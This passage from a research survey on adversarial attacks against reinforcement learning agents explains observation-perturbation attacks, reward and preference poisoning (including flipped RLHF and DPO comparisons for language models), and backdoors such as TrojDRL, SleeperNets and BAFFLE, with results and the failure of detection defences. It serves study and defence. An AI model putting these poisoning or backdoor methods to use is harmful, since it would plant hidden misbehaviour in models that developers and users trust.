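Neither value nor preference measures exactly how much a mistake would lower the return. In the delivery robot example, the robot's position on the bridge and the last position on the road before the goal both have a value of 10, and the robot may be equally sure of its action in both places. But a wrong step on the bridge lowers the return from that point by 20, while a wasted step on the road lowers it by only 1. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest action values, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), which is 20 on the bridge and 1 on the road. This measure still assumes that the agent acts normally after the mistake, so it can miss a mistake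 that does little harm itself but sets up a more harmful one later.

### Luring an agent to a chosen state

The second attack of Lin and colleagues steers the agent into a state that the attacker has picked. The attacker first trains a video prediction model, which takes the current frame and a series of actions and predicts the frame that will follow. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Sample 2,000 action sequences, predict where each one leads, and keep the 400 that end closest to the target.
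2. Sample new sequences that resemble those 400, and repeat until the search settles on a plan.
3. Alter the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.
4. Look at the state that results and plan again from there.

Planning again after every action lets the attacker recover when the agent doesn't take the intended action or the prediction was wrong.

In three of the five games, the agent ended up close to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. The attack did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, so compounding error limits the attacker as well as the agent.

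Lin and colleagues chose each target by running a random series of actions and recording where it led. Every target was therefore reachable, but few were likely to be disastrous, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an attacker could steer an agent into a particular crash.

### Attackers that plan for the whole episode

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced two attacks for minimising an agent's return, which differ in whether they account for later rewards. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack shows the agent whichever permitted observation changes its action probabilities most, whether or not the new action does any harm. In the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker first learns the agent's action values by watching it, then picks the observation that leads to the action with the lowest value. These values include later rewards, but the attacker estimates them on the assumption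 that it won't interfere again.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested the learned attacker described earlier, which other researchers call SA-RL. It trains to minimise the victim's return over the whole episode and doesn't need the victim's weights. It has to learn how to change every number in the observation, which is difficult when the observation is an image.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the attacker's learning problem smaller by splitting their attack, PA-AD, into two parts. A "director" learns over whole episodes which way to push the victim's choice of action. An "actor", which does no learning, then uses the victim's gradients to find the permitted observation that pushes the choice furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of thousands of pixel changes. Sun and colleagues prove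 that the best attack of this form is as strong as any possible attack. PA-AD needs white-box access to the victim.

They ran all these attacks on the same four simulated robots, which had learned to walk or run by ordinary PPO. The average returns were:

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
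| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Testing with random noise would have made the Ant robot look almost safe, since it lost only 7% of its return.

The learned attackers did far more damage than MAD, partly because they plan a sequence of attacks. But Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan later attacks, closes between 34% (Ant) and 74% (Walker2d) of the gap between MAD and the stronger learned attacker, so much of the advantage comes from estimating which wrong actions do the most harm.

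The rest of the gap also reflects how well each search worked. SA-RL and PA-AD have the same goal, so they would do equal damage if both found the best attack. But on Hopper their results differ by 476, three times the difference between Robust Sarsa and SA-RL.

The robots' behaviour gives better evidence of planning. Zhang and colleagues found that Robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive return, while SA-RL made them travel backwards and earn negative returns. Making a robot travel backwards requires the attacker to keep steering it for many steps, whereas a single push can be enough to topple it.

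On Atari games, SA-RL almost always failed. On RoadRunner, an agent that scored 46,278 when not attacked still scored 43,615 under SA-RL. Its score fell to 17,012 under an attack that only tried to make its preferred action less likely at each step, and to 0 under PA-AD. Planning ahead therefore doesn't help an attacker that can't learn the plan in the time available.

Learned attackers also need a lot of training. In later tests by Liang and colleagues, PA-AD trained for 5 million frames against Atari agents that had themselves trained for 6 million. In a simulator, the attacker can practise on a victim that never changes and restart after every failure. The results don't show how well an attacker could learn against a working machine, where failed attempts might be detected.

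### Why plain adversarial training often failed

A common defence for image classifiers is to generate attacks during training and teach the network to give the right answer despite them. Early attempts to do the same with agents often backfired. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents under attack at every step. When tested without attacks, the Hopper agent scored about 6, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training, and the Walker2d agent scored −113, compared with 4,620. Attacking only half of the training steps raised these scores to just 174 and −11.

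One likely reason is that an agent has to discover good behaviour for itself. A classifier trained on altered images still gets the correct label for each one, but an agent under attack sees only the results of its own misguided actions. If it falls over every time, it never learns what reward it would get for walking. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues address this problem with the rule described earlier, training only against attacks that leave the agent some way to succeed.

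The attacks used in training also had poorly chosen objectives. One such attack searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value, V(ŝ), but the agent can assign an observation a low value without responding to it with a harmful action. An agent trained this way has little practice against attacks that choose observations for the actions they trigger.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested another version of adversarial training, which also used the agent's value estimates to choose attacks. This time the Hopper agent kept most of its ordinary performance, with a return of 2,755, but the strongest attack reduced it to 291. An undefended agent scored 636 under attack. Adversarial training can therefore avoid the collapse in ordinary performance and still leave the agent vulnerable.

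On Atari games, the weakness seems to lie mainly in the network. Adding altered frames to a DQN's replay memory did little to stop small changes in the image from changing the action. On RoadRunner, an agent trained this way scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 under one. Kos and Song mapped the actions that a Pong agent chose for images close to a given frame. Retraining on altered frames made the agent more resistant to FGSM, but the map was still a patchwork of different actions and seemed even more fragmented than before. Resistance to FGSM is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

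### Defences that worked better

Unlike adversarial training, the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues does not interfere with the agent while it gathers experience. The penalty sometimes improved performance without an attack, raising the return of a Humanoid robot from 5,271 to between 6,401 and 6,624, depending on how they computed the penalty. On HalfCheetah, however, it roughly halved the return without an attack.

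An agent with a smooth network can still follow a route that leaves no room for error. To address this, the same group proposed ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The developer alternates between training the attacker against the current agent and training the agent against the current attacker, so the attacker keeps looking for new weaknesses as the agent improves.

Alternating training alone did not work well for complex robots. On Ant, Zhang and colleagues found that the return under the strongest of six attacks was 33 with alternating training alone, 716 with memory added, and 3,765 with both memory and the smoothness penalty added. An agent with memory but no alternating training scored −513, so the agent had to train under attack to learn how to use its memory.

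WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, considers the worst case without training an attacker. It adds a second critic that estimates the return under the worst attack. This critic's target is the Q-learning target with the worst next action in place of the best:

r + γ min Q̲(s′, a′)

where Q̲ is its own estimate, and the minimum covers every action that some permitted observation could make the agent take in the next state, s′. A program that computes limits on the network's output supplies this set of actions. The set may include actions that no attacker could actually cause, which makes the estimate too pessimistic but not too optimistic, apart from the critic's own errors.

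The agent then learns to choose actions that have high values under both critics. WocaR-RL also applies the smoothness penalty more strongly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. Training on Hopper took 2 million steps, compared with 5 million for alternating training.

Liang and colleagues tested these defences with random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. They also included PA-ATLA, which is alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker. The ATLA agents here have both memory and the smoothness penalty. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under any of the five:

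| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

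WocaR-RL had the best worst-case score on all four robots, though its agents still lost between 29% and 43% of their return.

Some agents had adapted to the attacker they trained with. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 against PA-AD but only 1,529 against SA-RL, which is normally the weaker attack on that robot. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL agent learned to crouch. Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping may be another sign of adapting too closely to one attacker.

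A robustness score can quickly go out of date as attacks improve. The Ant agent with the smoothness penalty scored 3,412 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack when its developers published the defence. At the same perturbation radius, it scored 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

Robustness can also disappear when the radius grows. These are the scores of WocaR-RL agents on Atari games under PA-AD:

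| Game | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,220 | 1,096 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 44,156 | 38,954 | 8,239 |

Increasing ε from one brightness level to three reduced the RoadRunner score by almost four-fifths. A test at one small ε is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a slightly larger change, and even weaker evidence of how it would handle a sticker on the lens, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

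### False images that change the meaning

Adding noise to an image rarely changes what it shows, even when ε is large. A pedestrian is still visible through the noise, and a good enough defence can remove the noise. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defences look strong largely for this reason. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the whole image with a realistic one that shows something else. In a driving simulator, it can remove the pedestrians from a crossing.

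SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. The attacker trains the model to produce the next frame from the preceding frames and actions. During the attack, two signals adjust the image as it forms. One uses the victim's action values to push the image towards something that will make the victim choose an action that is bad in the true state. The other uses a network trained on genuine frames to keep the image realistic.

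SHIFT-O bases each false frame on what really happened, so most of the scene stays correct. SHIFT-I bases each one on the false frames the victim has already seen, which builds up a consistent but imaginary history. These frames may show that the car has already passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead.

Sun and colleagues attacked a standard DQN and five agents with defences. CAR-DQN is the method of Li and colleagues that keeps the largest error in the Q-values small. DP-DQN is a version of Sun and Zheng's pessimistic agent, and both it and DMBP use diffusion models of their own to reconstruct the true image. Without an attack, the standard DQN scored 34.1 on Freeway and 75.4 on the shooting game Doom. Under attack, the average scores were:

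| Agent | Freeway: SHIFT-O, every step | Freeway: SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps | Freeway: SHIFT-I, every step | Doom: SHIFT-O, every step | Doom: SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | −354 | 55 |
| Smoothness penalty | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 | −375 | 62 |
| WocaR-RL | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 | −300 | −38 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 | −335 | 61 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | −116 | 64 |
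| DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | −185 | 65 |

The defences helped on Freeway, but none kept the score close to normal when SHIFT attacked every step. Older attacks did much less damage to DP-DQN. Even at ε = 15/255, PA-AD reduced its Freeway score only to 29.0. Some of the Doom averages are very uncertain because each comes from ten runs with widely varying results.

The Doom results also limit what one can conclude from the timed attack of Lin and colleagues, which did as much damage when it targeted a quarter of the steps as an attack on every step. In Doom, SHIFT-O did little harm to most of the agents when it attacked a quarter of the steps, even though it picked steps where a wrong action looked harmful. The agents apparently saw enough genuine frames in between to recover. SHIFT-I doesn't allow the same comparison, because it keeps showing imaginary frames between its deliberate attacks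 to keep the observations consistent.

The number of wrong actions also poorly predicts the damage. On Freeway, rotating the image by one degree changed 26.9% of DP-DQN's actions, and the agent scored 27.2. SHIFT-O, which chose images by how harmful the resulting actions would be, changed only 22.8% of actions but reduced the score to 21.8.

SHIFT assumes an attacker with unusually good access, who sees the true state at every step, knows the victim's action values and defences, and can replace the entire image before the victim sees it. A single trustworthy sensor could expose SHIFT-I, since its imaginary history may be far from the truth. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth, but objects can vanish abruptly between frames, and an agent that compares its observations with each other might notice.

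### Agents with learned world models

Some agents act on earlier images as well as the latest one. DreamerV3, for example, learns a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change. The agent keeps an internal summary of what it has seen, updates it with each new image, and uses the summary to choose its actions. A false image can therefore affect many later decisions, but earlier genuine images may dilute its effect.

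In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 agents on a simulated walking task and on Pong. They computed 600 strong perturbations, each of which lowered the agent's estimate of its future return. From these they extracted 32 patterns that accounted for most of the variation. During the attack, they adjusted only how much of each pattern to add to the current image, and smoothed the mixture so that it changed gradually.

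With ε = 24/255, DreamerV3's return fell from 952 to 704 on the walking task and from 21 to 3 on Pong. PA-AD reduced the two returns by only 17% and 19%. This ε is 94 times the radius that often halved the scores of Huang and colleagues' early Atari agents, so DreamerV3 looks far more robust than they were.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, which they argue dilutes brief, unconnected changes. Their results only partly support this explanation. Adding a single fixed pattern to every frame reduced the return on the walking task by 23%, more than any of the older attacks that computed a new perturbation for each frame. But on Pong, the fixed pattern was one of the weaker attacks. Smoothing the perturbation in their own attack made it less noticeable but apparently not stronger, since removing the smoothing slightly increased the damage on the walking task, from 26.1%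 to 26.8%.

Another of their tests compares short-term and long-term goals more cleanly than the contest between MAD and the learned attackers. They kept the same procedure but built and guided the attack with the agent's prediction of its immediate reward instead of its estimate of future return. The damage on the walking task fell from 26.1% to 4.8%. An attack that targets only the next reward can therefore do much less damage than one that targets future return.

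These figures come from five episodes per attack, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much the episodes varied, so small differences mean little. The attack began at step 200 of 1,000, so it could not affect roughly a fifth of the walking return.

The weak result for PA-AD needs particular caution because Wang and colleagues limited every attack to signals they could compute from the victim's own networks, whereas PA-AD's director normally learns from the rewards of whole episodes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, memory alone gave PPO robots little protection against SA-RL. An attacker that trained on DreamerV3's actual returns might do much more damage than any attack in this test.

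## Experiments that corrupt what an agent learns from

The proofs about corrupted rewards mostly cover small or linear tasks. To test how corruption affects deep agents, researchers corrupt the training data in a simulator, train an agent on it, and measure the agent's return with the true rewards.

### Corrupting rewards while the agent trains

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests an attacker that doesn't know the agent's learning algorithm or how actions change the state. The attacker watches each state, action and reward during training and changes a few of the rewards before the agent receives them.

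The attacker generates a random policy, which assigns an arbitrary action to every state. In the action evasion attack, the attacker lowers the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the arbitrary one, so the agent learns to avoid that action in each state. In a maze with a single way out, this will probably make the agent avoid the correct turn at some junction. In an open room, however, the agent can take another route. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested the action inducing attack, which lowers the reward for every action that is not close to the arbitrary one, so the agent learns to follow the random policy.

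Like the attack that cut the late reward at the fork, both attacks need fewer changes as the agent learns to avoid the penalised actions. On the Hopper robot, agents trained for 600,000 steps. Each change altered the reward by 25, while a good policy earns only about 4 per step, and the attacker could make at most 100 changes per episode. The table gives the return of the best policy the agent found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, SAC and TD3, two common learning algorithms for continuous control, reached about 3,500.

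| Share of rewards changed | SAC: random steps | SAC: action evasion | SAC: action inducing | TD3: random steps | TD3: action evasion | TD3: action inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

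Changing 1% of the rewards at random steps had almost no effect, because random changes don't make any action look better than another. With the same number of changes, action evasion left the TD3 agent with less than 5% of its normal return. The sharp drop between 0.5% and 1% may depend on when the attacker ran out of changes, since an agent with enough training time left could then learn from the true rewards.

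Xu and colleagues tried the attacks on eight tasks. The attacks usually worked, but they failed against one version of DQN on LunarLander. The researchers suggest that their assumptions about how efficiently the agent learns may not hold there. The task may also be part of the reason, since Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that some tasks are intrinsically robust.

Reversing the sign of each reward requires the attacker to tamper with every step. When limited to 1% of steps, this attack left the TD3 agent on Hopper with a return of 3,157. Developers who test a defence only against reversed rewards may therefore overestimate it. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to an attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular policy.

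### Corrupting rewards in stored data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded steps, such as doctors' past treatment decisions. Offline learners are designed to avoid actions that the data don't cover, so an attacker can't easily make them learn behaviour that nobody recorded.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed the Policy Contrast Attack for this setting. The attacker has the whole dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. It works in three stages:

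1. Reverse the sign of every reward and train an agent on the result. This agent learns nearly the worst behaviour that the data cover.
2. Use the true rewards to train several agents that perform well in different ways.
3. Raise the reward for recorded actions that resemble the bad agent's, and lower it for those that resemble the good agents'.

If an action resembles those of both the good and the bad agents, the attacker raises its reward. The victim then trains on the altered data, in which bad behaviour appears to earn the highest reward.

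The researchers gave each attack the budget needed to reverse a randomly chosen 30% of the rewards. They compared the Policy Contrast Attack with that random reversal and with RPP and RPI, two attacks they adapted from online training. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "replay" data from everything such an agent did while learning, and "expert mix" data from a partly trained agent and an expert.

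| Data and learner | No attack | All rewards reversed | 30% reversed at random | RPP | RPI | Policy Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert mix (TD3+BC) | 91.0 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| Hopper, expert mix (TD3+BC) | 105.9 | 16.9 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 82.1 |
| HalfCheetah, replay (IQL) | 44.3 | 1.1 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| Walker2d, medium (CQL) | 81.8 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 73.1 |
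| Walker2d, replay (IQL) | 80.2 | −0.2 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Hopper, replay (CQL) | 85.2 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 30.3 |

The Policy Contrast Attack reduced the total score by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversal. It was the strongest of the limited attacks on four of the six datasets, but it wasn't consistently the most damaging. On one dataset, RPP eliminated almost all performance, while the Policy Contrast Attack reduced it by only 15%.

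On the Walker2d medium data, the agent kept 83% of its score even when the attacker reversed every reward. All the recordings came from one reasonably competent policy, so a cautious learner had little bad behaviour to copy. Replay data include the agent's early failures, and learners copied those when all rewards were reversed.

### How a backdoor works

A developer can easily notice when an agent performs badly after training, and may never deploy it. An agent with a backdoor passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when a trigger appears.

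In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that played six Atari games. During training, the attacker occasionally stamped a trigger, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, onto the corner of a frame. The attacker then changed the reward to 1 if the agent responded with the attacker's target action, and to −1 if it did anything else. In a stronger version, the attacker also replaced the agent's action, so that half of the stamped frames came with the target action. The attacker left all other frames alone, so the agent learned to play normally when the patch was absent.

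The attacker stamped 20,000 frames out of 80 million, or 0.025%. That is a tiny share but still a lot of examples, and all of them taught the agent the same rule. After training, the agents took the target action on 99–100% of stamped frames. In an untargeted version, which needed more stamped frames, the attacker rewarded random actions, so the trigger made the agent act at random. These are the average numbers of frames before agents lost a life in Breakout, starting from a random point in the game:

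| Agent | Trigger on every frame | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 723 | 613 |
| Backdoor, attacker changes frames and rewards | 26 | 621 |
| Backdoor, attacker also changes actions | 24 | 660 |
| Untargeted backdoor | 20 | 741 |

The ball takes about 20 frames to return to the paddle, so the agents typically missed the first or second ball after the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, they survived about as long as the ordinary agent.

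### Why a fixed reward can fail

TrojDRL gives the agent the same bonus for taking the target action, whatever the action leads to. This works in Atari games, where a wrong move on one frame often matters little. It can fail when the action prevents the agent from earning later rewards.

Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 at every step for driving normally, with γ = 0.9, so that the future from any step is worth 10. The target action makes the car crash and ends the episode. The attacker shows the trigger once and sets the reward at that step to c for crashing and −c for any other action. Crashing is then worth c, while any other action lets the car drive on and is worth −c + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − c. The agent prefers to crash only if c is above 4.5. With γ = 0.99, c must be above 49.5.

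*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) shows that a very large c can make an agent take a slow route instead of a fast one, because the slow route has more steps at which the trigger, and therefore the bonus, might appear. The agent then performs worse even when there is no trigger, which can reveal the attack. The paper also proves that for any fixed c, there is some task in which the agent does not take the target action.

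SleeperNets solves this by adjusting the rewards at two neighbouring steps. At the step with the trigger, the attacker subtracts the discounted value of whatever comes next:

false reward = ±c − γV(s′)

The agent will still collect that future value, so the two terms cancel and only ±c remains. In the car example with c = 1, crashing earns 1 and brings no future value. Driving on earns −1 − 9 = −10, followed by a future value of 9, for a total of −1. The agent now prefers to crash, no matter how much later reward it gives up.

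The attacker also adjusts the reward at the step before the trigger, so that the agent's estimate for that step is the same as if the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the agent would learn to seek or avoid situations where the trigger might appear. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the best policy under the false rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and is optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent.

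A real attacker doesn't know the exact values, so SleeperNets waits until an episode ends, estimates each value from the rewards the agent went on to earn, and edits the recording before the agent learns from it.

Rathbun and colleagues compared it with TrojDRL and with BadRL, which also uses fixed rewards but picks moments when the target action would do the most harm. All three attackers could change only observations and rewards, and all used simple handmade triggers. Each cell gives the probability that the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger, followed by its ordinary return as a share of an unattacked agent's, capped at 100%:

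| Task | Limit on altered observations | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Robot car among obstacles | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
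| Highway merging | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

TrojDRL did well where the agent could recover from the target action. In the trading task, that action was to bet everything on a fall in Bitcoin's price, but the agent could reverse the bet the next day. Both fixed-reward attacks did poorly in the highway task, where merging right at the wrong time can cause a collision. BadRL may have done especially badly there because it picks the moments when the agent has the most to lose.

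Another test varied only how much of the future value SleeperNets subtracts. On Car Racing with c = 10, the success rate was 22% when it subtracted nothing, 74% when it subtracted half, and 100% when it subtracted all of it. On Breakout, the success rate was 100% even when it subtracted nothing. This is good evidence that a fixed bonus fails in Car Racing because of later rewards, although each figure averages only three training runs, and results varied widely among the runs that subtracted half.

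A success rate of 100% does not measure how much damage the attack does. Rathbun and colleagues calculated the rate by adding the trigger to observations from a normal episode and checking which action the agent would choose. They did not measure how much return the agent loses when an attacker shows it the trigger during a real episode.

### Backdoors in stored data

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) did measure that loss for agents that learn offline. An attacker who only edits data can't wait for the agent to try a bad action and then reward that action. Giving good actions a low reward when the trigger is present isn't enough, because it doesn't teach the agent which bad action to take.

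BAFFLE trains a bad agent on the same data by having it minimise its return. It then adds the trigger to some of the recorded observations, replaces their recorded actions with those the bad agent would take, and attaches high rewards. For a driving task, the trigger was a white square that covered 1% of the image.

The researchers altered 10% of the data for three robot control tasks and one driving task, and trained agents with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents scored only 3.4% lower on average than agents trained on clean data. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, or about 5% of an episode, their return fell by an average of 63%, 54% and 65% on the robot tasks and 47% on the driving task.

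The loss was therefore about ten times the share of steps the attacker disturbed. Gong and colleagues also found that one long appearance of the trigger did more damage than several single-step appearances that added up to the same number of steps. An agent can often correct one bad move among good ones, but several in a row can take it too far off course to recover.

### Flipped human preferences

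A language model's reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, r, and models the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer A to B. The reward model fits this with a score gap of ln(80/20) = 1.39 in A's favour. If an attacker flips 10 of the judgements for A, the gap shrinks to 0.85. If the attacker flips 40 instead, the gap becomes −0.41, and the model scores B higher than A.

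The language model then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model. Under the best policy for this objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model picks A almost every time with either 0 or 10 flips, but picks B 98% of the time with 40. Moderate corruption can therefore have little visible effect on the trained model's choices, but training can also turn a slight preference for the wrong answer into near certainty.

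In practice, most pairs of answers have only a few judgements. A flipped judgement then matters mainly because the reward model generalises from it to other answers with similar features. RankPoison, an early attack from *RLHFPoison* (2023), relies on this. It selects comparisons to flip so that the reward model scores longer answers higher in general, while trying to preserve the model's overall accuracy.

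Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Yang and colleagues analysed flipped comparisons for a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how probable each answer is. They showed that flipping a comparison changes the gradient of the training loss by βΔψ, whatever the policy's current weights, where Δψ is the difference between the features of the preferred answer and those of the other one.

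The change is constant because the pull that a flip removes and the pull it adds in the opposite direction always sum to the same total. If the policy already closely fits the original judgement, the flip removes almost no pull and adds nearly the full pull in the opposite direction. If the policy favours neither option, the flip removes half the full pull and adds half in the opposite direction.

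To make the policy settle on a chosen target, the attacker needs a set of flips whose combined push cancels the honest data's pull away from that target. If this pull has length g and no feature vector is longer than 1, the attacker needs at least g/(2β) flips, which is 15 when g = 3 and β = 0.1. The pull adds up over all the comparisons, so a larger dataset generally requires more flips. Yang and colleagues also prove conditions under which no set of K flips can succeed. Roughly, an attack is hard when individual comparisons have little influence and push the policy in many different directions.

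They tested two methods of finding which comparisons to flip, using 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They secretly chose 7 of the 50, computed the policy that would result from flipping them, and gave that policy to the attacker as its target. Both methods found all 7. The resulting policies were about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on honest data. One method took 0.69 seconds and the other about a seven-thousandth of a second.

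These results are weak evidence of how many flips it would take to steer a large language model. The experiments were designed so that a solution existed, and the attacker altered 14% of the judgements and knew the features and every comparison. For policies that aren't log-linear, the effect of a flip also changes during training, so the attacker can't simply add up a fixed effect for each flip.

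### The loop between a policy and its data

Corrupted rewards can have a longer-lasting effect when an agent collects its own data. False rewards change the agent's policy, the new policy visits different states, and the agent then has fewer chances to collect data that would correct the error.

Suppose action A truly earns 1 and action B earns 0.5, and the agent estimates each by averaging the rewards it has received. An attacker reports 0 for the first 50 tries of A and then stops. The agent now needs just over 50 correctly rewarded tries of A before its average rises above 0.5. If it learned from data in which A appeared half the time, this would take about 100 more episodes. But an agent that picks its own actions now prefers B, and it will never recover unless it sometimes explores. If it chooses at random in 2% of episodes, it tries A in only 1% of them, and recovery takes about 5,000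 episodes.

To isolate this loop, researchers could give two learners the same false reward function, let one collect its own data, and train the other on data from an unattacked agent. The experiments on deep agents described here don't make this comparison.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues in 2022 come nearest to measuring how much return agents lose because an attack changes the data they collect. On the MountainCar task, they found that after a few rounds of training, the agents rarely took the actions that the attacker penalised, so their data had clearly changed. But a learner with fixed data would also come to avoid penalised actions, so this result doesn't show how much of the lost return was due to that change.

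Comparing the attacks on Hopper also gives only suggestive evidence. Changing 1% of the rewards ruined a TD3 agent that was collecting its own data, while an attack with a much larger budget lowered the score of an offline learner with expert-mix data by 22%. The loop between an agent's behavior and the data it collects may explain part of this difference, but the learners, attacks and data quality also differed.

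Zhang, Ma and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a much smaller task, the row of five squares. Their adaptive attacker benefited from steering where the agent gathered its data, though it could also see and respond to the agent's current Q-values.

Corrupted data can do great damage even when it has little or no effect on the data collected later. BAFFLE works on a fixed dataset, and SleeperNets edits each episode after it has ended, leaving the agent's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. When DPO uses stored comparisons, flipped judgements don't affect which answers people compare. They can if developers keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest answers, because a poisoned model may stop producing the answers that would expose the error.

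### Defences and what they miss

Gong and colleagues retrained their poisoned agents on clean data, but this did little to remove the backdoor. The return in the presence of the trigger improved by at most 8.1% on any of the four tasks, and on one it fell slightly. Clean data never contain the trigger, so they don't train the agent to respond to it differently.

Other defences look for poisoned training examples by examining the network's internal activations. Activation clustering assumes that a network has one typical pattern of activity when it chooses an action on clean input and another when it responds to a trigger. Kiourti and colleagues found that 20,000 stamped frames among 80 million were too few to form a separate group. The method failed even when they raised the share to 10%, because the clean frames on which the Breakout agent chose the target action already formed two groups,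 and the stamped frames fell into one of them. On BAFFLE's data, activation clustering and a related method had average F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.34. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors without the training data by searching for a small pattern that makes the network choose the same output for many different inputs. On Breakout, it recovered a pattern close to the real trigger when the backdoor had a single target action. It failed when the trigger made the agent act at random, because the trigger didn't consistently produce one output. It also failed to recover BAFFLE's triggers.

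Some newer defences are specific to reinforcement learning, but attackers have also found new places to insert backdoors. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes one attack that works through a component of the training software. Another alters the finished model during packaging or distribution, so inspecting the training data can't reveal the backdoor. This second attack evaded two defences designed for reinforcement learning, including SHINE.

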